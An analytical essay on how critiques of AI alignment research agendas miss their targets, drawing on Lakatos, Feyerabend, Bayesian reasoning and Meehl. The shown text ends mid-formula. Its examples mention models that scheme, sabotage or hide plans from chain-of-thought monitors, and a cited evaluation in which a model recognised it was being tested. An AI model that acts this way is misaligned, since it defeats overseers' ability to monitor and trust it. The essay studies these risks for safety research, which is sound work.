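# Moving targets, strawmen and unfalsifiable cores in critiques of AI alignment research agendas

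## What an alignment agenda claims and how a critique can miss it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim as behaviour "in line with human intentions and values". Researchers mostly pursue this aim through agendas, which are long-running programmes of work with a shared approach and some account of how it would make advanced AI safer. They often argue about which agendas deserve the effort. Many of these arguments go wrong because critics attack a plan that its proponents have dropped or never held, because proponents under pressure defend a weaker claim than the one they advertised, or because neither side can name a result that would count against the plan.

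People can misunderstand each other even over the word "alignment". The common definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most researchers work on behaviour alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps goals and values in its definition, notes that the current emphasis is on behaviour, and warns that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. One researcher can therefore report that a training method aligned a model, meaning that it now behaves well in tests, while another denies it because nobody has shown what the model's goals are, and both may be right.

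Much of the worry behind alignment research is about systems more capable than the people who check them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong.

### What makes an agenda

A single paper usually answers a narrow question by reporting what happened when researchers trained or tested a model in some way. An alignment agenda combines a view of the danger, a method for dealing with it, and a theory of impact, which is the chain of steps by which proponents expect the research to reduce risk from AI.

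Chain-of-thought monitoring is a compact example. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers on this agenda set up human or automated monitors to read it. They worry about a model that schemes, or games its tests, and shows no sign of it in the final answer. Their theory of impact is that the written reasoning reveals what the model is about to do, so a monitor can flag it and someone can step in before any harm. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, notes that this works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's real reasoning and training does not push the model to disguise it.

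Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts the work of the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas and gives a theory of impact, which it calls a "theory of change", for each. On the survey's website, the entry on pragmatic interpretability has a sentence on the approach, a sentence on how it should help, ten researchers' names, an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff and a list of papers and posts. An agenda may be held together by a method, an aim, or just a set of people who work with one another. The reviewers regard the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic as very coherent. At the other extreme they put "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models based on their outputs, which they estimate occupies more than 500 people and which they call "leaderless and unselfconscious". An agenda without a leader has nobody to write its theory of impact.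 The reviewers' version for iterative alignment consists of several assumptions, including that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to reach than alignment, and that training a model towards wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind have written down an agenda that concentrates on misuse, where a person uses an AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Against misalignment, they propose to train the model as well as they can and to use monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. They also list their background assumptions and explain how each one affects the plan. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that fit into existing training. They assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly for a given increase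 in computing power and research effort, so they expect to find their mistakes by testing as systems improve. A critic who refuted the assumption about jumps would seriously weaken the agenda, even without disputing any experimental result.

Three agendas will come up often.

Assistance games are models in which a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing what that payoff is, and learns about it from the person's behaviour. Researchers first called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Those who work on them want to find out what can go wrong when people take part in training an AI, and to build tools that help the AI learn what those people want.

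Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Positive AI* (2023), a paper on designing AI for wellbeing, cites it as a successful example of technical alignment work on large language models.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this work as building up from single neurons and connections to the circuits that drive the network's behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the hope is to alter or constrain the circuits behind bad behaviour while leaving useful abilities intact.

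### A result, a method, or the whole line of work

Suppose a group reports that its monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, caught 95 of the model's 100 sabotage attempts. One critic may dispute the result because the attempts were too obvious, or because a second team reran the test and caught 60. Another accepts the result but disputes the method, because written reasoning may not show what produced an answer. A third accepts both but argues that the agenda will not make advanced AI safer, because companies will eventually train models whose reasoning nobody can read.

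Researchers can settle a dispute about a result by checking the data and rerunning the experiment. Disputes about a method take longer to settle, but experiments can provide evidence. For instance, researchers can plant a hint in a question and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. The claim that the whole agenda will help is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet and about what companies will do with them.

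Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a critique almost entirely of this last sort in 2022. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not keep up, and asked of one proposal after another whether it would survive that moment. Soares warmly endorsed more interpretability research but objected to its theory of impact. Interpretability would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, if the AI's design happened to let people aim it at a concept of their choosing, and if the tools gave enough understanding to do the aiming. Soares doubted all three. Even a very good new interpretability result would do little to answer this objection. But the sharp left turn is also a forecast, so Soares's critique is about as hard to test as the plans it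 criticizes.

### Why the claim to help is so hard to test

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain the difficulty in terms of feedback. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. But they cannot safely test whether a very advanced AI is aligned by putting it where it could do serious damage. They have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, readings of a model's internal states, or small models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, focus mainly on plans to hand alignment research to AI agents, but they hold that this judgement is error-prone whether people or AI agents make it.

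Proxies can also fail in ways that are hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment.

In most sciences, researchers eventually correct bad judgements. Physicists believed in the luminiferous ether, a medium thought to carry light, until the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905 led them to abandon it. The error wasted effort but did little other harm. In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues argue, a mistaken assurance could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake. They include choosing between research directions among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human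 judgement is systematically flawed, so critics of an agenda should be as humble about their judgement as its supporters.

Shah and colleagues are more hopeful because they assume that capabilities will not jump. If each generation of AI resembles the last, tests on this one give some evidence about the next. Many disputes about agendas depend on how far that holds. Shah and colleagues also point to an "evidence dilemma", in which people have to prepare for the most severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. A critic therefore cannot simply ask everyone to wait for better evidence.

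A more mundane obstacle is that proponents make many of their largest claims outside papers. To compile its survey, Arb Research went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and a year of Twitter. It found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker explains a change in a whole team's direction that two blog posts had announced the day before. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post about the entire field, concludes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. The post presents this as a set of intuitions, and a critic who wants to contest it must first decide what "fast enough" means. Soares had only conversations to go on for part of the 2022 critique,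 and one proposal came from someone whose name Soares had misplaced.

Arb Research also looked for published criticism of each agenda and found technical critiques "somewhat rare".

### Four ways of missing

An agenda may change before a critique of it appears. A critic might spend a year refuting a plan to have people read every line of a model's reasoning, then publish just after the group has switched to automated monitors. This need not be underhanded. Shah and colleagues tell readers to expect changes, and Arb Research updates its map of the field every year and keeps a "Graveyard" for inactive agendas. The old objection may also apply to the new plan, but someone has to show that it does.

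A critic may also attack a strawman, a version of the claim that is easier to refute than the one its proponents hold. For example, a group might claim that monitoring will catch clumsy sabotage by present models, and a critic might refute the claim that monitoring makes any AI safe. Critics can easily do this in good faith. Soares warned readers that his post was probably misunderstanding the proposals, or rounding them to "stupider versions of themselves". Critics often mistake how bad a situation an agenda is meant to handle. Arb Research labels agendas by the case they aim at, from optimistic to worst, and lists chain-of-thought monitoring under the average case. Showing that a model bent on hiding its thoughts could defeat the monitor therefore doesn't refute the proponents' claim. It may still be a good reason to fund other work if the worst case is the one that matters, but the critic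 has to argue for that separately.

Sometimes the proponents of an agenda change their claims. A group tells funders that its monitors will keep advanced AI safe, answers a critic by saying that it only ever hoped to catch careless errors, and then repeats the larger claim in next year's proposal. This is usually called motte-and-bailey, after a type of castle whose defenders lived in the open bailey and retreated to the fortified mound, or motte, when attacked. The return to the larger claim distinguishes this tactic from a real concession, and a group that gives up the larger claim for good deserves credit for doing so.

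Finally, an agenda may have no failure condition, meaning no result, stated in advance, that would lead its proponents to drop or change it. For example, a group might treat every act of sabotage its monitor catches as proof that monitoring works, and every act it misses as proof that monitoring needs more staff. Even a critic who describes such an agenda accurately can't point to a result that its proponents have agreed would count against it.

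Stating what would falsify a claim doesn't make it testable if that result could never occur. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents attempting real research tasks, gives an example from outside alignment. An agent hypothesized that work combining three particular technologies was an emerging frontier and not yet an established field. It said the hypothesis would be wrong if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three and those papers had a mature common core. But by the agent's own count, only about 0.67% of the papers mentioned all three, so no plausible reading of the data could have reached the threshold. One can check an alignment agenda the same way, by asking whether its proponents themselves think the failing result could happen.

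Critics are often at fault when they address an outdated version of an agenda or misstate its claims, because they could have read more recent work or asked. When a claim is weakened in response to criticism, or nobody has said what would count as failure, the proponents are more often responsible. But a group that changes course without announcing it is partly to blame for outdated criticism, and if its members describe its aims differently, a critic can't represent all of them accurately with one description. Proponents who keep an agenda after a bad result are also not always being evasive. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists may reasonably protect a programme's central assumptions for a time.

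One exchange can contain several of these faults. Suppose a critic quotes a group's three-year-old proposal, which promised that monitoring would make advanced AI safe, and argues that monitoring cannot do this. The group replies that the critic is out of date and that its latest paper claims only to catch some sabotage in current models. The group is right about the paper, but its leader repeated the old promise in a talk last month and, when asked what result would change the plan, said it was too early to tell. The critic should have read the latest paper, but the group is also at fault for still making a promise it says it has dropped.

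## Lakatos on research programmes and their protected assumptions

When a prediction fails, at least one of the premises behind it is false, but logic alone can't identify which. Scientists can't test a theory on its own, because they also need assumptions about their instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of outside interference. If a theory C and these other assumptions B together imply an observation that doesn't occur, then C and B can't both be true, though either one still could be. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

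In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines astronomers at the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England working out the positions of some bodies orbiting a distant star. The positions contradict the best theory of gravity. The bodies can't be seen even with an optical telescope, so the astronomers calculated the positions from radio signals using a theory of radio optics. Most people would say that the theory of gravity had failed, but the astronomers could blame the theory of radio optics instead. In Lakatos's view, the experiment shows only that the two theories clash, and scientists have to decide which to treat as a source of facts.

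Karl Popper, whose philosophy Lakatos set out to repair, asked scientists to say in advance which results would make them give up a theory, and regarded a refusal as dishonest. Critics who complain that an alignment agenda has no failure condition make much the same demand. Lakatos thought a lot of excellent science could not meet it. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he remarks that Popper's question would have stumped some of Newton's followers as much as it did some Marxists. When Newton's theory first appeared, it could not properly explain the moon's motion, and astronomers later knew for decades that it didn't fit Mercury's orbit either. They kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one.

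Popper might have objected to this summary. Lakatos distinguished three versions of Popper, called the crudest a strawman invented by others, and built on the most sophisticated. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) that Popper protested, "I am not a Trinity".

### The core and the belt

Lakatos proposed judging research programmes, meaning series of theories that share a hard core of commitments, instead of single theories. The core is irrefutable only because the programme's members decide to treat it that way. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A rule that Lakatos calls the negative heuristic forbids members to blame the core when a prediction fails. They must instead change something in the protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses about such matters as instruments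 and starting conditions.

Lakatos used to tell a story in lectures about a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian astronomer suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling it, works out where the small planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope. When nobody can find the small planet, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. The satellite records no cloud, and the astronomer blames its instruments. Lakatos considered this good science, although it sounds like a parody of someone who can't admit defeat. His reason was that each new suggestion gave astronomers something to look for that they had no other reason to expect, and he supposed that the predictions eventually came true. Declaring the planet an exception to Newton's laws would have given them nothing to look for.

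A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed sun. His third law ruled this out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so in the next model both moved round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored their pull on one another, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and only later let the planets disturb each other's orbits. According to Lakatos, Newton made the early changes for theoretical reasons and must have known that the first models were false, so refuting one of them would have told him nothing new. A critic who refutes a deliberately simple model in alignment research should check whether the researchers ever meant to keep it.

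### Prout's whole numbers

William Prout suggested in an anonymous paper of 1815 that the atoms of every element are made of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of any pure element should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine appeared to be an exception, because the chemist Jean Stas put its atomic weight at 35.5.

That number contradicts Prout only if the sample was a single pure element. Chemists had put the gas through every purifying procedure they knew, and they assumed that whatever remained was pure. Prout's supporters kept his claim that atomic weights are whole numbers and attacked this assumption. They overturned one accepted theory of purification after another, but some elements still did not fit. Stas concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, immediately answered that Stas's experiments were exact but that the methods behind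 them might be imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes proposed that some atomic weights were only averages, but his new theories of how to separate the components were wrong.

All of them had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910 the physicist Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption and worked with the idea that two substances can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two such forms, now called isotopes, with atomic weights close to 35 and 37, so Stas had correctly measured their average.

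Lakatos concluded that chemists never had a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. That is easier to say in hindsight. A chemist in 1870 could see that the programme had improved chemical purification, but could not have known whether the chlorine anomaly would ever be resolved. Lakatos also simplified the history. In his main text he describes Prout as fully aware of the anomalies and blaming them on impure samples, but in a footnote he admits that Prout denied there were any and claimed that chlorine's weight was exactly 36. The case illustrates well how a programme can protect its core and benefit from doing so, but it is weaker evidence that chemists really reasoned this way.

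### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos needed a way to tell Prout's kind of stubbornness from the useless kind. His criterion applies to a series of theories, each made from the same core and a revised belt. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new, unexpected fact that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if some of these new predictions also turn out to be true. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. For a whole programme, Lakatos relaxes the second condition. Every change must still add predictions, but they need to be confirmed only "intermittently".

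Lakatos first counted a fact as novel only if earlier knowledge made it improbable, or even impossible. He gave no credit to someone who sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and predicts that the next swan will be white. But this standard also excluded Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers had known about for nearly a century before Einstein's theory explained it. Most people counted that explanation as a triumph. Lakatos accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's suggestion that a known fact should also count if no rival programme predicts it and nobody designed the programme's core to explain it.

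The later years of Niels Bohr's research programme on the atom are an example of degeneration. Bohr's theory gave a formula containing the term m² for the light that two-atom molecules emit. When measurements contradicted the formula, Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1), which fitted the data but led to no new predictions. Such patches accumulated until a rival programme, wave mechanics, overtook Bohr's in the mid-1920s. Wave mechanics also explained the later patches, so an ad hoc change isn't necessarily false, but Bohr's followers had no good reason to expect such a change to be true apart from the data that had prompted it.

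By this standard, calling an alignment agenda's core unfalsifiable is not a criticism. The core of Newton's programme was also unfalsifiable in the relevant sense, because its supporters would not let a failed prediction count against it. The critic has to look at what the proponents changed after each failure and whether the changes led them to expect anything new. Even a finding of degeneration doesn't oblige anyone to drop the programme. Lakatos thought that an objective reason to eliminate a programme comes from a rival that explains its past successes and predicts more. But he also wrote that the core may "crumble" once the programme stops anticipating new facts.

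### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without a success. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend therefore asked, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl 2024, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*). A programme that has failed for fifty years might succeed next year, so it is hard to see what Lakatos's criterion forbids.

Feyerabend developed this into a dilemma. If scientists and funders abandon every programme that degenerates, they will end some that would have recovered, and Lakatos had criticized Popper for that kind of haste. If they may continue with degenerating programmes, the criterion doesn't affect what anyone does. Feyerabend compared the second possibility to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

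According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos replied that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or grant-giving bodies. He thought people may keep working on a degenerating programme as long as they admit its condition, including its failed predictions and its lack of new ones. In effect, he asked them to keep an honest public record. Musgrave and Pigden do not think this escapes the dilemma. They found no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend and call the matter an open problem.

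The reply offers little guidance, since a funder with one grant to give still has to decide who gets it. But it does forbid hiding failures. If a group's leader promises more in talks than its papers claim, Lakatos would let the group continue its research, provided it did not hide which of its larger predictions had failed.

An honest record can still support the wrong verdict. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments was degenerating, and that the rival programme, which relied on heredity, was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn reported massive rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, and the environmental programme took the lead.

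Branahl thinks Lakatos's two categories are too few and adds a third for "stagnant" programmes. A stagnant programme must have gone so long without empirical success that its own researchers see a problem, and no rival can be doing better. The obstacle must lie outside the theory, as when nobody can afford the necessary equipment, and the question must be too important to drop. Branahl has fundamental physics in mind, where some theories have gone untested for decades.

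Few proponents of an alignment agenda could claim this status for the whole agenda, though they might be tempted to because they cannot yet test their methods on the advanced systems that worry them. The field has dozens of agendas, so each usually has a rival, and researchers can test many of the assumptions on present models. Waiting for advanced systems is also only a temporary excuse, because a group that promises results only on more capable models has to produce them when those models arrive. Branahl's last condition is the weakest, because he treats generous funding and a new generation of researchers as signs that a programme matters, and a failing programme can have both if it is fashionable.

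### What a novel prediction could be in alignment

Unlike Newton's followers, who wanted to explain how the planets move, the members of an alignment agenda want to make AI safer, so they are betting that their research will be useful as well as true. A group could discover many surprising facts about neural networks and do nothing for safety. Its work would rightly count as progressive science by Lakatos's criterion, but appraising the agenda also requires predictions about the steps in its theory of impact.

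In chain-of-thought monitoring, the core might be the claim that a model's written reasoning reveals enough of its plans for a monitor to be useful. The protective belt would contain assumptions about the quality of the monitor and the effects of training. Suppose a monitor caught 90 of 100 sabotage attempts by last year's model but only 50 of 100 by this year's. Proponents could say that the 50 it missed were not serious attempts. That reply protects the core but gives them no new prediction to test.

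The proponents could also blame a change in training. They might say that this year's developers rewarded brevity, and the model learned to leave its plans out of the text. They predict that if the developers train a copy without that reward, the same monitor will catch at least 80 attempts. If it catches 85, they have turned a failure into support for the agenda, much as a Newtonian would by finding the hidden planet. If it catches 50 again, they may still adjust the protective belt and try again, but the failed prediction still counts against the agenda.

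Such a prediction should also be surprising. A group that forecasts success on a slightly different model with the same kind of sabotage is only predicting another case like those already seen. Because agendas compete for staff and money, a group should also predict that its method will do something the next-best method will not. For example, one team could hide a fault in a model, and a second team could look for it with and without a new interpretability tool. If ordinary testing finds the fault just as often, researchers may still have learned something about the model from the tool, but the result does not yet justify including it in a safety plan.

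Zahar's amendment is also useful here, because researchers already know of many ways in which models misbehave. If a method designed for one of them also explains another, and no rival method does, its proponents deserve some credit even though the second problem was already known.

Some alignment research is mathematical or conceptual and makes no forecasts about experiments. Lakatos had a standard for such work too, which he applied to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of how evidence supports theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his complaint, Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and each attempted answer raised smaller problems. Researchers in Carnap's programme solved many of these and looked busy, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos objected when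 researchers solved only problems they had created themselves, though he accepted a programme's departure from its original problem if it solved a more interesting one. One can apply the same standard to a theoretical alignment agenda by checking whether its latest theorem still concerns a danger that somebody outside the agenda would recognize.

Lakatos's patience with research programmes needs a limit in alignment that it didn't need in chemistry. He used "rejecting" a programme to mean deciding to stop working on it, so his tolerance covers continuing the work but not relying on its results. Bowkis and colleagues saw the danger of a mistaken assurance in that reliance. One can consistently fund an agenda whose predictions have so far failed and refuse to let any safety decision depend on it.

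### Do shifting definitions of AGI show degeneration?

In a 2026 online forum essay, an independent author used Lakatos to argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is a degenerating programme. The main evidence is that the definition of AGI keeps changing. By the author's account, AGI once meant human-level ability across all cognitive domains, with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as the benchmark. Google DeepMind researchers replaced this in 2023 with graded levels of capability. OpenAI then defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and in 2026 academics argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, using a definition that left out understanding and autonomy. The author concludes that each change followed an embarrassment, narrowed the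 goal and produced no predictions.

Lakatos did condemn people who rescue a theory by reinterpreting its words, which is what the essay alleges. If a company had forecast AGI by 2025, missed the date and then redefined AGI so that its existing model qualified, that would be a clear case. But the essay doesn't show that anyone did this. Its definitions come from different people with different purposes, and a professor's loose definition can't rescue a company's forecast. Lakatos also required a series of theories to share a core, and the essay never shows that these people share one. The order of events is also wrong, because OpenAI had already published its economic definition in its 2018 charter.

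Some of the changes made the target harder to reach. When chatbots began to pass informal versions of the Turing test, some people decided the test was inadequate and asked for more. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 did the same with a set of puzzles meant to resist brute-force computing, on which leading models at first scored about 1%. The author also concedes that building larger models produced real surprises, such as the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, but discounts them because they do not show that models can handle truly unfamiliar tasks. That objection may be fair, but it concerns what the models can do, and the history of definitions does not strengthen it.

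The author's own theory is that current systems only rearrange what they have learned. It comes with five predictions, all of which the author marks as confirmed. One is that definitions of AGI will continue to loosen. The evidence for this prediction is the same history that the essay began with, so it isn't novel on either Lakatos's definition or Zahar's. To the author's credit, the essay lists results that would weaken the theory and gives a probability for each.

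The author warns that alignment researchers rely on a definition of AGI that keeps changing. The definition matters little for most of their work. For example, it doesn't affect whether a monitor catches sabotage. The warning does apply to a developer that promises to adopt certain safeguards once it has built AGI, because that developer could postpone them by changing the definition.

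## How much a failed test should count against an agenda's core

Lakatos let scientists shield a programme's core from failed predictions, but he gave them no way to calculate how much each failure should lower their confidence in it. Someone who assigns probabilities to the core and the auxiliary hypotheses before a test can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The members of a programme may still keep working on its core after a bad result, but to follow the rule they must lower their confidence in it.

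The philosopher Jon Dorling applied Bayes' rule to Duhem's problem in *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (1979) and concluded, in agreement with Lakatos, that a refutation may have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the hard core. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach later made the approach widely known in their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*.

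### Dividing the blame

Call the core H, the auxiliary A and the bad result E. P(E | H) means the probability of the bad result if the core is true. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is the same as odds of 7 to 3. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds on H after the test = odds on H before the test × P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)

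The auxiliary enters through P(E | H), because the core can be true while the auxiliary is either true or false. If the two are independent,

P(E | H) = P(E | H and A) × P(A) + P(E | H and not-A) × P(not-A)

and P(E | not-H) has the same form.

In an invented example, a group predicts that its monitor will catch at least 80 of 100 sabotage attempts, and the monitor catches fewer. H is the claim that a model's written reasoning reveals enough of its plans for a monitor to be useful. A is the claim that this particular monitor is good enough to notice those plans. Before the test, an observer gives H a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent. A result below 80 has a probability of 0.05 if both claims are true and 0.5 otherwise.

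If the core is true, the probability of the bad result is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.275. If the core is false, it is 0.5. The bad result therefore lowers the odds on H from 2.33 to 1.28, and its probability from 0.70 to 0.56. The same calculation lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.27. The observer should now think that the monitor was probably not good enough and that the core is still more likely true than false. Proponents who blame the monitor first are reasoning correctly, provided they admit that the core has lost some support too.

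Suppose the group keeps building new monitors and each one fails. Each new monitor has the same even chance of being good enough, so each failure multiplies the odds on H by 0.55. The probability of H falls to about 0.28 after three failures and 0.11 after five, even though each excuse, on its own, was as reasonable as the first.

Now suppose the group had promised only that its monitors would "help with" sabotage. That promise is so vague that a disappointing result has a probability of 0.4 even if the core and the auxiliary are both true. Each failure now multiplies the odds that the core is true by 0.9, so even repeated failures lower them slowly.

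| Failed tests | Probability of H, sharp prediction | Probability of H, vague prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Vague predictions protect a core better than any single excuse does, because they weaken every test at once. Even a perfect excuse, such as proof that the first monitor was never switched on, cancels only one failure, and the other four would still bring H down to 0.18. Critics tend to focus on the excuse, which is easy to see, when they should often examine the wording of the original prediction.

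A group can get similar protection by running tests that nobody trusts. If each monitor had only a 0.1 chance of being good enough, the probability of H would still be 0.59 after the sharp prediction failed five times.

A prediction is "vague" here if it hardly rules out the bad result, so a prediction without numbers can still be sharp. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982), a sequel to the first paper, showed that when the theory and the auxiliary together excluded what scientists observed, numerical precision made no difference to how blame for the failure was divided between them. Precision did matter when a prediction succeeded, because a precise prediction is less likely to succeed by luck.

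### What the rivals would have predicted

Dorling's main example is the moon, which appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers hailed this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation. The observations then contradicted the combination of Newton's theory and the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. Astronomers dropped that assumption and treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment for Newton.

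Dorling argued that this was correct, even though it looks like bias. Suppose an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the earth's rotation 0.6. On Dorling's figures, Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while the assumption falls to about 0.003. Newton's theory loses so little because nearly all of its serious rivals had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling guessed that, of the probability an astronomer would have given those rivals, only 2% went to theories that predicted such an effect, so abandoning Newton would not have explained much. Howson and Urbach got a similar result for Prout's whole numbers. In their reconstruction, a chemist who was 90% confident in Prout before learning chlorine's atomic weight should have been about 88% confident afterwards.

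A failed test can count mostly against the hypothesis that was more probable beforehand. Dorling showed this by swapping the confidence levels, so that the theory started at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell to 0.07.

Dorling contrasted the moon case with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose, Marxists could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how much power workers had. But by Dorling's account, the rise was almost certain under the rival theories, so the failed prediction badly damaged Marx's theory as well.

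A critic of an alignment agenda should therefore ask who expected the failure. In the invented example, the bad result had a probability of 0.5 if the core was false. If that probability were 0.9 instead, because the main alternative view was that training makes a model stop writing its plans in its reasoning, a single failure would lower the probability of H from 0.70 to 0.42. A critic who predicted the failure beforehand and gave a reason has a much better case than one who only noticed it afterward.

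The excuse also has to fit the particular result. When astronomers photographed the 1919 solar eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity, two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil produced conflicting results. Those from the slightly larger telescope matched Newton's theory better, and the astronomers discarded them. They had no direct evidence of a fault at the time, but heat could plausibly have distorted the telescope's mirror and shifted the stars' images from the positions Einstein's theory predicted towards those Newton's predicted. Nobody could easily think of a fault that would have shifted the other telescope's images the opposite way. Similarly, a monitor's weakness explains missed sabotage quite well, but explains it poorly if the monitor caught every subtle attempt and missed the clumsy ones.

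### Credit earned by risky predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that defending a theory by changing its auxiliaries is worth the trouble only if the theory already has "money in the bank" and its programme is not plainly degenerating. A theory gets money in the bank by predicting things that would be very strange coincidences if it were false. In Meehl's example, nobody is impressed by a theory that correctly predicts some rain next April. A theory that correctly predicts which five days it will rain is more impressive, and one that also predicts the number of millimetres on each day deserves to be taken very seriously.

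The rule agrees with the Bayesian calculation. If the group with the monitors had first made five sharp predictions that came true, the probability of H would have risen from 0.70 to 0.94, and a later failure would have lowered it only to 0.89. Five successes with the vague prediction would have raised it from 0.70 to only 0.79. An agenda that avoids risk by making vague predictions therefore gains too little support to justify explaining away a later failure.

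Meehl also restricted which changes are acceptable. Proponents who add an auxiliary assumption to explain a failure in one setting must not ignore it in the settings where the theory did well. Meehl compared doing so to gerrymandering. For example, if proponents blame a monitor's poor results on training that rewarded brevity, they also have to explain any good results with models that received the same reward.

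Much research in psychology earns little credit by this standard, because it predicts only that one group will score higher than another or two things will rise together. Meehl thought that almost everything in psychology is correlated with almost everything else. In one very large sample, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, most of which nobody had chosen with sex differences in mind. With enough data, a researcher will nearly always find some difference, and a guess about its direction will be right about half the time even if the theory is worthless. Meehl had made this complaint in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), where he noted that better experiments make such predictions easier to confirm, whereas in physics they make predictions harder to confirm. An alignment group that predicts only that its training will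 improve a model's honesty score earns little credit for much the same reason.

A prediction that narrowly fails can also support the idea behind it. The Einstein-de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and the result differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Nobody could find an error in the calculation or a plausible disturbance to explain the difference. According to Dorling, physicists still rightly took the result as strong support, because a result even that close to the prediction would have been extremely unlikely without the currents. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

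### Meehl's index

Meehl proposed a "corroboration index" to quantify a theory's record. Ladislas Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* gives the formula, which uses the *Spielraum*, the range of values that people considered plausible before the test.

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (size of the miss ÷ *Spielraum*)

intolerance = 1 − (width of the predicted range ÷ *Spielraum*)

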